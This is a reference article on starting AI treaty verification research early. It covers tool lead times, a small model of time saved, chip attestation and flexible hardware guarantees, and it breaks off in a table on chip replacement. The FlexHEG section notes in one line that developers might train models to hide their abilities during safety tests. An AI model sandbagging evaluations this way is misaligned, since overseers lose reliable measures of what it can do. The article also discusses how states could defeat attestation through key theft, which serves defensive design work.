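# Should research on verifying an AI treaty start before any treaty exists? The argument from long lead times

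## The argument and what would count against it

Verifying an AI treaty means checking, by methods the checking side trusts, that a state is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. No treaty yet limits how states develop the most capable AI systems, and most of the tools for checking one are prototypes or proposals. A small research field has worked on these tools since 2020. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools, recounts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called that year for methods from cryptography and computer security to make AI development verifiable. Many people in the field think the work cannot wait for a treaty, and leading staff of the major AI companies took the same position in July 2026.

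AI chips are processors specialised for the enormous amounts of arithmetic that AI systems need. Data centres are the buildings that house these chips, often many thousands in each. Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Most verification proposals concentrate on the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because chips are physical objects, which states can control more easily than data or algorithms.

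The tools fall into three families:

- Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement, made with a key built into it, about what it is or what it has run.
- Location checks estimate where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a known server, and chip registers record who holds which chips and where.
- Proofs of training are evidence that a model came from the declared data, code and computation, and recomputation tests such a declaration by rerunning a random sample of the work.

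### The premises

The case for starting early has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Rival states will not accept limits on AI that they cannot check.
2. The tools for checking take years to develop, make and install.
3. The political opening for an agreement may come suddenly and close soon.
4. Therefore research on the tools must start before governments agree on anything.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make nearly this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They warn that if work on verification mechanisms starts only once the risks are acute, for instance after a catastrophe, there may be no time to finish. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also advises starting early on one tool, secure testing of another country's models. Baker (2023) makes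 an earlier version of the argument, about institutions as much as devices, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He recommends an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will. His evidence is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones.

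The first premise rests on the danger that a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on will end up weaker. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI for this reason. Harack and colleagues describe this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by cheating. Cooperation can last when the same players meet repeatedly, provided that each can detect cheating and punish it. Their historical example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states concluded only after spending decades solving the problem of verification.

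Other treaties went ahead without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations would not seriously threaten them. Of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 examined in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), nearly 40% had no oversight, meaning no inspections, self-reporting or consultation procedure. Disputes over verification are also not always the main reason talks fail. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) found that verification was often blamed for problems in negotiations over weapons in space, although other political and strategic disputes did more to hinder them.

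These findings show that the premise does not always hold. They are weaker evidence against a narrower version, which covers only limits on something that a state values highly and where a rival's secret violation would be dangerous. The 40% figure covers agreements of every kind across two centuries, so it does not show that rivals accept unverified limits on the weapons they value most. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical weapons case because of its potentially high strategic value. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes a weaker claim that fits the record better, which is that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

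The second premise also has an exception. Inspectors need no new technology to visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think that such inspections could begin immediately. But these inspections require physical access, which governments may refuse. The premise therefore applies only to tools that would reveal less to the inspecting side or check more than the number of chips. Published estimates of the lead time for these tools mostly range from one to five years.

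Baker and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as examples of sudden openings. Both led to relatively quick cooperation, in the second case between enemies. But "quick" cooperation can still take years. Baker's earlier study traces the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the missile crisis, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968, six years later. That would be long enough to develop many of the proposed AI tools from scratch.

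It is easier to show that openings close than that they close quickly. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. But the favourable period they describe lasted from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed, which is again more than a few years. The third premise is strongest as a statement about risk. Nobody can rule out a short opening, and a lack of tools would do the most harm if the opening were short.

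### What has to start first

"Starting first" can refer to research, manufacture or installation, which have very different requirements. Research means designing a tool, building prototypes and paying people to break them. A university, a company or a single government can do much of this alone. Manufacture means settling on a design and producing it in volume. Installation means putting the tool into the data centres that an agreement would cover, including the rival's.

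In *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said that designers must settle changes to a chip about a year before its first production. He said at least another year then passes before the new chips make up most of the world's computing power. A finished design would therefore need about two years to become useful, because releasing a new chip does not change the AI chips already in use. Separate devices that attach to existing chips could avoid part of this delay, though they would still have to be made and fitted. Baker and colleagues list two kinds: taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use.

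Consent becomes harder to get at each stage. A laboratory prototype needs no foreign government's approval, but a monitoring device in a Chinese or American data centre needs the owner's cooperation and, for treaty purposes, the trust of both governments. The need for trust also affects the research. Scher and Thiergart note that each side would need confidence that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the chip or its protective casing. A tool that one country designed alone might have to repeat much of its testing with the other country present. The argument from lead times is thus most persuasive for research. For manufacture and installation, it also assumes that somebody will pay for equipment, and accept it, before a treaty requires it.

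### Two objections

The first objection is that work stalls without negotiating demand, which means governments asking for a tool because they are negotiating, or preparing to negotiate, terms that need it. Without that demand, a research group has no obvious customer, and it may also lack the hardware for realistic tests and a rival government to say what would convince it. The state of the AI field gives the objection some support. The Institute for Progress optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It considers the technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone, and it found no organisation with a mandate to have the tools ready in time. A state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

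The depth of verification in past treaties also seems to have depended on politics. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, scored treaties on the intensity of their verification. Three of the four highest scores went to agreements between Washington and Moscow. The centre credits political symmetry, meaning that each side had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from the other. The danger of the weapon explained less. If that holds for AI, alarm about the technology will not by itself create the demand needed to put verification tools into use.

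Supporters can answer that customers other than negotiators might want the technology. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, pointed out in the same interview as Fist that leading chips already contain secure components that their makers added for ordinary security reasons. Commercial demand can pay for part of the work, but it is less likely to pay for resistance to a hostile state that owns the chip and can take it apart.

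The second objection is that researchers who do not know an agreement's terms may build a good tool for measuring something the agreement does not limit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing technical rules is a separate and unsolved problem, so a checker might establish that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train without anyone knowing whether staying under that number keeps the world safe. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that the computation used in training will not always indicate what a model can do, since models can gain abilities from extra computation during inference. Amodo, which makes such tools, also faces this difficulty and asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some of its tools serve several rules and others are tied to a single claim.

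Egan replies that nobody needs to agree beforehand on what to govern, so long as the technology is ready when agreement comes. Baker and colleagues give a technical reason to believe this. Verifying many different rules, from compulsory safety tests to a halt in development, involves identifying the models, data and code that a data centre used. A tool that does this would remain useful through many changes in a treaty's terms. Egan's reply is weaker for specialised equipment. Scher and Thiergart's list of projects needing an early start includes a chip that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Such a chip would be of little use under a treaty that restricted inference.

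### A simple model

A small model, which is this reference's own illustration, shows how much depends on these objections. Suppose that:

- a tool has a lead time of *L* years at full speed, from serious research to a tool installed and usable under an agreement;
- an agreement comes in *A* years, and full-speed work begins then at the latest;
- work before that date runs at a fraction *s* of full speed;
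- the tool fits the terms with probability *q*, and early work on a tool that does not fit saves nothing.

In *A* years the early work completes the equivalent of *sA* years at full speed. It cannot save more than the whole lead time, so the saving is the smaller of *sA* and *L*, and it counts only if the tool fits. Given an agreement, the expected years saved by starting now are

*q* × min(*sA*, *L*).

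Suppose a verification tool takes five years to develop and an agreement is reached in three. If early work runs at full speed and the tool is certain to fit the agreement, starting now saves three years, and the tool is ready two years after the agreement instead of five. If early work runs at 30% of full speed and the tool has an even chance of fitting, the expected saving is 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.45 years, or between five and six months.

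| Speed before demand (*s*) | Chance of fit (*q*) | Expected years saved (*L* = 5, *A* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The objection about demand is a claim that *s* is low, and the objection about fit is a claim that *q* is low. Because *s* and *q* are multiplied together, moderate doubts about both reduce the benefit a great deal.

In all four rows *sA* is smaller than *L*, so increasing the lead time from five years to ten would not change the savings from early work, but it would lengthen the wait that remains after the agreement. Suppose the opening lasts three years after the agreement. With *L* at five, full-speed early work on a tool that fits leaves two years to go and finishes in time, while work at 30% leaves 4.1 years and misses the opening. With *L* at ten, both miss it.

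The time saved by starting early also depends on which stages can begin without an agreement. If manufacture and installation must wait for one, and research accounts for two of the five years, early work can save at most two years, however long the wait for a treaty.

The formula takes the agreement as given, so it leaves out the more ambitious claim that ready tools make an agreement more likely. Scher and Thiergart make that claim, citing Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The field is divided. Naci Cankaya reports in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people at a workshop on verification reached no clear consensus on how far proven tools would change leaders' decisions. Daley argues that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint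 where there is none. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it cannot make a bargain acceptable to a side that objects to how the benefits are divided. Even so, Daley wants joint testing before treaty positions harden, and Friedman calls verification research a sensible investment.

Past and present projects provide evidence about the three quantities the argument depends on. How long they took to get from first research to a usable tool is evidence about *L*. How much progress they made while no negotiator was asking for the tool is evidence about *s*, and how closely the finished tool matched the terms governments finally sought is evidence about *q*.

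## Published estimates of how long AI verification would take

Three of the reports already introduced each cover many verification tools, so they are good sources for estimating the lead time *L*. Scher and Thiergart dated their report November 2024 and released it again in June 2025. Harack and colleagues published theirs in July 2025, as did Baker and colleagues.

The published estimates take different forms. Scher and Thiergart give a range of years for each of dozens of tools. Harack and colleagues compare what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues sort the tools into six "layers", each meant to check an agreement on its own, and describe the problems that must be solved before each layer can be used.

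| Type of tool | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | At once to under a year, given access | Comparatively quick to set up | Interviews and whistleblower schemes need little preparation |
| Devices added to existing chips or networks | 1–3 years | Perhaps several months | Design problems unsolved; possibly millions of devices to make and fit |
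| New security features inside chips | 2–5 years, including time to spread | Several years to spread | Severe security problems; replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion |
| Secure data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | Both of their main schemes need one | Small trusted clusters still to be built |

Estimates for individual tools vary more than these rows show. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years for checking a chip's location by timing its replies, and one to five for recomputation. For software that would stop a chip from performing the operations used in training, they estimate two to fifteen years and add that it may be impossible.

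Much less has been published on costs. The $120 billion figure is an illustration, which Baker and colleagues got by multiplying 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia's estimated data-centre shipments in 2023, by $30,000 each. Owners replace old chips anyway, so waiting for the normal cycle would presumably cost a government much less extra, but it would take longer. Added devices involve a similar trade-off. One sensor for every chip would mean making millions of them, while one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work.

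### What the estimates rest on

Nobody has installed these tools under an AI treaty, so nobody has timed the whole process. The figures are mostly expert judgement.

Scher and Thiergart reviewed earlier research and talked to specialists. They call their estimates quick and preliminary, and say they have low confidence in most of them. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "medium" feasibility rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary technical advance in a year. Building and installing the result could then take thousands of people, but they assume this step would be easy. They describe these assumptions as "very optimistic".

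The ranges are rough and differ even within the report. One table gives one to four years for inference-only chips, while a later passage gives at least two years for development and testing alone, before mass production. The report also warns that such chips may prove effectively impossible, a risk not reflected in the ranges, which cover only how long success would take.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and also offer more concrete evidence. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting confidential computations. Baker and colleagues also calculate that recording everything passing through one network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so a practical tap would have to sample the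 data or analyse it as it passed. This evidence shows that the engineering problems are real, but not how many years they would take to solve.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make difficult assumptions about the technical problem, for instance that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. But their favourable forecast depends on a more hopeful assumption, that governments will make a serious effort. Without political will, they expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable.

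The three reports also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. Scher co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage, who heads an institute for AI verification, co-wrote both July 2025 reports.

### Years of research, or ready within a few years?

The reports seem to disagree. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research and development before anyone can use them. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres "within a few years".

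The two reports conflict much less than they first appear to. Harack and colleagues also say that states cannot verify such rules today, and they consider a period of five years. Most of Scher and Thiergart's ranges end at or before five years. The reports differ mainly in emphasis, with one stressing how unready the tools are and the other how soon a determined effort could finish them.

Two real differences remain, one of which concerns devices added to existing equipment. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months. For one such device, which would report a chip's location, Scher and Thiergart expect one to two years of development and another year for mass production and fitting. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different devices. The first is for simple equipment that older, less advanced factories could make,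 with a narrow purpose such as recording network traffic. The second is for a secure processor sealed with the AI chip in a case that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Developing a device quickly would not complete the system either. Both of the main schemes that Harack and colleagues propose also need a neutral data centre, where the two sides could run checks on secret data that neither could take away. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a facility of this kind would take one to six years, because the two sides would worry about backdoors from every supplier of its hardware. The scheme can't be ready before its slowest necessary part, so if the data centre took six years, the whole scheme would miss the five-year mark even if the devices were ready in months.

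The other difference is over how secure the chips already in use are. Some leading chips offer confidential computing, a feature meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner while the chip works on it. Harack and colleagues think this feature could allow a rapid rollout. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips will withstand attacks by a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure and estimate that new ones would add at least two years.

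The technical question that affects the lead time most is whether existing chips can withstand attack by the best hardware security teams. States could investigate this before they agreed on anything, and it comes first on Harack and colleagues' list of research priorities. If the chips withstood attack, one route to verification would become much shorter. If they failed, governments would know that they needed added devices, new chips or more intrusive inspections.

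### What governments could do at once

The strongest objection to the argument from long lead times is that inspectors could count chips and install cameras without new technology. In its 2026 summary, MIRI repeats that states could do this "almost immediately with current technology" and does not revise the earlier estimates, which were given in years.

Besides counting chips, inspections could verify an agreement to switch chips off for a time, which would be fairly easy at known sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cameras or visits could confirm that particular servers had no power, or even that the chips were stacked on a table instead of installed in racks. A total halt would have a serious drawback, because it would also stop useful work. But the lead time depends on the rule as well as the technology, since checking that a chip is off takes much less technology than checking that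 it is doing only permitted work.

"Almost immediately" also needs qualification, because millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of these chips. Inspectors could begin with the sites that a state declared, but they would need other evidence, such as production records, whistleblowers or intelligence, to find the rest. The estimate for continuous joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre is under two years. Negotiating inspectors' rights would take additional time.

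The main drawback of the verification methods that could be ready soonest is their intrusiveness. The table below, based on estimates from Scher and Thiergart, shows what the inspected state would have to accept.

| Method | Estimated time | What the inspected state must accept | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Almost at once | Foreign staff and cameras inside data centres | Declared chips are present, or are switched off |
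| Inspectors read the code | 1–2 years | Foreign staff seeing some of its most secret work | No large training run is under way |
| Inspectors see the code briefly, then sensors watch for changes | Under 2 years | Brief access to code, then permanent sensors | Chips keep to approved kinds of work |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | 1–2 years | Inspection of cables and cameras, but no access to code | Chips cannot easily combine for a large training run |
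| Secure devices beside existing chips | 1–3 years | Physical access to fit them, and trust in their design | Where chips are, or what they are doing |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Trust in the chip's design, with less need for visits | Where chips are, or what they are doing |

The trade exists but is uneven, because a state might accept one form of intrusion and refuse another. Counting chips requires access to a building but reveals little about the models inside. Reading code exposes secrets directly, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live at the site for a time with restricted contact with their home country.

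The slow-connection method is attractive for this reason. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text does not. Inspectors could confirm, without seeing the code, that chips sat in groups of perhaps 128 with only slow links to the outside. But the limits could also block the production of images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make them ineffective.

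Even with more advanced tools, verification would still need some inspectors. Both schemes that Harack and colleagues propose rely on the two sides inspecting the hardware and then monitoring it continuously. The technology mainly protects secrecy, by letting the inspecting side learn whether a rule was kept without learning much else.

Scher and Thiergart say that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. This weakens the case for starting early if a crisis severe enough to produce an agreement also persuades governments to admit inspectors, who could then begin with existing tools. Early research is most valuable where governments want an agreement but still refuse to open their data centres or show their code. The engineering estimates can't settle how likely that is, because it is a political judgement.

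### Money and people

The estimates describe work at emergency speed, and the known funding was far below what that would require. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are secure add-ons to AI chips whose rules the parties could change later. In 2025 another charitable funder, Longview Philanthropy, announced expected funding of $2–10 million for governance mechanisms built into hardware, only some of which concern verification. These figures do not cover all of the field's funding, but Baker and colleagues also found that most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

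One reason is that ordinary computer security rarely faces the same problem. A company protecting its data can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the firm running the data centre, but a treaty inspector may have to assume that they are all working together under government orders.

If one researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, an assumption made here for illustration, $4.1 million pays for about 16 years of one person's work. A tool with a "medium" rating could need up to 200 years. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people work in the whole field. If all 50 worked on a single tool that needed 200 years of expert labour, they would take four years to do what Scher and Thiergart imagine in one. Many tools may need less labour than the upper limit, so these rough calculations are only an indication. In the terms of the simple model, they suggest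 that *s*, the speed of work before governments ask for it, has been well below 1.

The published ranges therefore estimate how long the work would take once it started at full speed, not when tools will arrive. A two-year project that began at full speed in November 2024 would have finished by now. In March 2026, MIRI was still writing that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's secret key.

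### Would AI-assisted research shorten the wait?

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates before AI systems could carry out long programming projects or write large formal proofs with little help. Both skills are directly relevant to verification research. One way to secure a verification tool is formal verification, a mathematical proof that its software or circuits meet their specification. Baker and colleagues describe this as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems, but they expected progress in AI to reduce the labour required. They also mention AI models that search code for weaknesses, and AI auditors that could examine a rival's secret data and then have their memory wiped.

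The research stage is probably shorter now than the 2024 estimates imply, especially for software. Analysing data from network taps and detecting false training records are largely software problems, so a team can test many solutions without building new hardware.

Attackers can also use AI, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that resist highly capable AI adversaries. A design that would have been good enough in 2024 may need more protection now, and adding it would use up some of the time saved. Automation could also weaken whistleblower schemes, a method available today that works partly because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will know about a violation.

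Manufacturing and installation times are unlikely to shrink as much. Fist pointed out that new chips would still need at least a year to spread, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that mass-producing sensors could take from many months to a couple of years. The two sides could also still be slow to test each other's designs.

The device that reports a chip's location would take an estimated two to three years in total. If AI made development twice as fast, the total would fall to between one and a half and two years, a saving of a quarter to a third. Even if development were instant, production and fitting would still take a year.

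Faster research reduces the time that starting early can save, because researchers could do more of the work after governments asked for it. Manufacture and installation, which are harder to start without a treaty, would then make up more of the remaining wait. But some practical work becomes harder with delay. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of AI chips in under a year, yet they list tracking existing chips among the work to start early. Each year without a register adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

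## Hardware attestation: chips that report what they run

Hardware attestation is closer to an existing product than any other proposed verification tool. Some AI chips can already sign statements about the software they have loaded, because companies that rent cloud computers want evidence that nobody else can read their data. A treaty could use this feature if the feature also worked against a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

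### How attestation works

Attestation uses two standard tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. A digital signature lets the holder of a private key sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

A typical attestation has four steps:

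1. During production, the manufacturer builds a private key into each chip, for example by permanently blowing microscopic fuses. It also issues a certificate, signed with the company's own key, confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it is loading. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The checking party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements and its security settings, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
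4. The checking party verifies the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the measurements with the hashes of software that it has examined and approved.

Confidential computing combines attestation with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Many chips also have secure boot, which lets them start only with system software signed by an approved party, usually the manufacturer.

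These steps cover the software present when the machine starts. A treaty on AI training would also need a record of what the machine loaded afterwards. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a method from the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the server's main processor and in the AI chip sign a record of the initial software. The same keys also sign a temporary key, which signs all the data and code loaded for training. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check them against the signatures.

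Handing over complete logs would reveal the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest automating the check, so that the auditor would receive only a signed certificate that the work had passed.

### What AI chips can already attest

By mid-2025, according to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore had introduced or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute had used the technology to run safety tests on AI models confidentially, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Developers had also released a limited open-source tool for certifying that a model came from particular code and data.

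These systems were far smaller than a treaty would need. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's confidential computing as an early release that worked only within a single server, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips in many servers. Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support larger groups of chips. Nvidia did not claim that confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

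Attestation also has a limit that better security would not fix. A valid report shows that a chip loaded certain software at a certain time, but the owner could run something else an hour later and never request a report. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose a form of secure boot that the owner could not turn off. The chip's system software would then certify every job, and the owner could not avoid or delete the certificates. Otherwise, inspectors would have to account for each chip's time another way, such as by recomputation. Neither method would reveal chips in a secret data centre.

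### When the chip's owner is a state

Commercial attestation is meant to protect cloud customers from the cloud company's staff and from other customers. A state that wanted to break a treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, and it would have specialist laboratories and as much time as it needed.

People with physical access to the hardware have already defeated commercial attestation. An attacker who obtained a chip's private key could sign a false report that would pass every check, because the signature and certificate would both be genuine.

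The manufacturer may be untrustworthy too. If a Chinese data centre used Huawei chips, American inspectors would be relying on certificates from a company under the Chinese government's authority. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia chips in the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could disclose the relevant parts of their designs, and that inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match. They consider this possible but difficult.

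Baker and colleagues found several signs that commercial demand has not paid for this level of security:

- leading AI chips lack a separate module used only for security, although the experts they interviewed often said that one would help;
- chip companies rarely hire the best outside laboratories to attack their products;
- rewards for reporting even critical hardware flaws rarely exceed $100,000;
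- stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release.

A government might pay far more than $100,000 for a way around an AI treaty.

Large violations may be easier to detect, because each chip has its own key, and a state that stole keys by physical tampering would have to repeat the attack on every chip whose work it wanted to hide. Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips undetected. Seals, cameras and random inspections would make it harder still, but they would also require admitting foreign inspectors, which attestation was supposed to make less necessary.

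A flaw in the chip's design would be more serious, because the same attack could work on every chip of that model. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with a software update, but they usually can't repair the hardware after production.

### Flexible guarantees

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, commissioned the main reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), whose rules the parties could change after installation. The agency was not negotiating a treaty when it commissioned them.

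*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. The first is a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and can monitor and encrypt the data passing between them. The second is a sealed enclosure around both chips. If somebody broke the seal, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys, and the system could also permanently disable the AI chip.

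Suppose a treaty limited the number of operations used to train a model. The guarantee processors in a data centre would record their chips' work and exchange authenticated messages. Together they could certify that the total was below the limit without disclosing the total or anything else about the model.

The rules would be software that the parties could replace. Before installing the system, they would decide who had to approve a change, which could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. Each chip might also need a new licence every three months, and the guarantee processor would stop a chip that had no valid licence or was running outdated rules. A state could then delay a new rule for at most three months, unless it defeated the hardware.

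This responds directly to the objection that researchers cannot know a treaty's terms in advance. Governments could install the hardware first, begin with a limit on training and later require safety tests, without replacing the chips. The hardware would be more likely to fit the eventual treaty (a higher *q* in the simple model) than a device that could check only one rule.

This flexibility has limits. A rule can only distinguish permitted from forbidden uses if the computation itself differs. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for weaknesses, which may involve the same computation whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. The hardware could also confirm that a model had passed a safety test, but developers might have trained the model to hide its abilities during testing. Researchers do not yet know how to make such tests reliable.

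States would also have to agree early about who could change the rules. A government might refuse chips that a group of foreign states could switch off. Designers could reduce this danger by guaranteeing that the chips would always run under a minimum set of rules that nobody could revoke. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if those permanent rules contained a security flaw, nobody could correct it without the users' cooperation.

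The system could instead be used only for verification. It would produce evidence but could not stop a chip, so it would give foreign governments no new power over the owner. States might accept this version sooner, although it would detect violations without preventing them.

#### Engineering doubts and costs

The enclosure is one of the hardest parts to build. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling system has to remove it without creating an opening for an attacker. Repairs are also hard, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. Putting many chips in one enclosure would simplify the design, but it would make a failure inside more likely and give an attacker access to more chips with each break-in.

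Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken those devices. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

They put the cost of a working version at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the four main parts of the work add up to roughly 50 to 90 years of one person's labour, before the work of combining the parts:

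| Part of the project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing options | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of the chips' computations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 14 or more |

This is a modest amount for a government or a large chip company. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million in 2024 was less than half of the lower cost estimate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described FlexHEGs as conceptual in June 2025. A prototype existed by then, but it only measured a chip's power use.

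Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they concede that it might arrive too late, or be unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough to use simpler methods. They still support starting now, partly because better hardware security would help protect AI models from theft even if no treaty followed.

### From design to installed chips

Petrie and Aarne considered four ways of putting the technology into data centres. Updating the software or firmware (the low-level code inside a device) of existing machines would be quickest, but it would rely on those machines' limited security. The other two options need new hardware, either AI chips with the technology built in by their manufacturers or devices made by other companies to add to existing machines. The table compares these two options, combining Petrie and Aarne's estimates with figures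 from Scher and Thiergart and from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress.

| Stage | New chips | Add-on devices |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 years to reach all leading chips, including the time to first production | Under 2 years to design and test one version of a FlexHEG |
| Fabrication | Designers must settle changes about a year before first production | Many months to 2 years to mass-produce sensors |
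| Security testing | Part of the design period, and longer if testers find a serious flaw | Part of the design period, and longer if testers find a serious flaw |
| Replacement or fitting | 2.7–3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for leading AI development | Depends on access to data centres |
| Total | 3.7–7.9 years | 2–4 years, if the devices are easy to integrate |

The range for new chips runs from the sum of Petrie and Aarne's low estimates to the sum of their high ones. They call the design estimate rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Their estimates also count only the time after manufacturers begin active work, so they leave out the time needed to persuade the manufacturers.

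Security testing is the hardest stage to schedule. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then asking the best available teams to attack the design, and only then manufacturing it. A serious flaw could force designers to start over, and finding it after production would be worse. Testing requires neither a treaty nor access to a rival's data centres, so it is a good candidate for early work.

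Add-on devices would be quicker mainly because nobody would have to redesign or replace the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data travelling between servers already passes through it, and Amazon uses its own cards in Nvidia-designed systems, which shows that the card can be replaced.

This option also has drawbacks. Baker and colleagues note that a device further from the chips can observe only part of the communication between them. Intercepting all of it would mean redesigning advanced equipment that sits beside the chips or in the same package. An attacker might also find it easier to disconnect an add-on device than a circuit inside the chip. The 2–4 year estimate assumes that none of these problems is serious. If one were, governments would have to wait for manufacturers to build the technology into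 new chips.

Data-centre owners buy new chips anyway, so if manufacturers included attestation for ordinary commercial reasons, it would spread without a treaty or foreign inspectors. This would avoid the usual problem that installation needs a rival's consent. However, attestation that spread this way would probably have only commercial-grade security, which may be too weak for a treaty.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

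Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has secure attestation. If the world's total computing power grows *g*-fold each year and no chips retire, the old chips' share of the total after *t* years is

*g*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, once estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips that exist at any given time would make up about 19% of the total two years later and 8% after three.

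Newer figures imply slightly faster replacement. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power eventually grows at the same rate. A November 2026 estimate put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over one year. A longer-run estimate from Epoch AI, published in January 2026 and covering the major chip designers, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

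| Growth in total computing power | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
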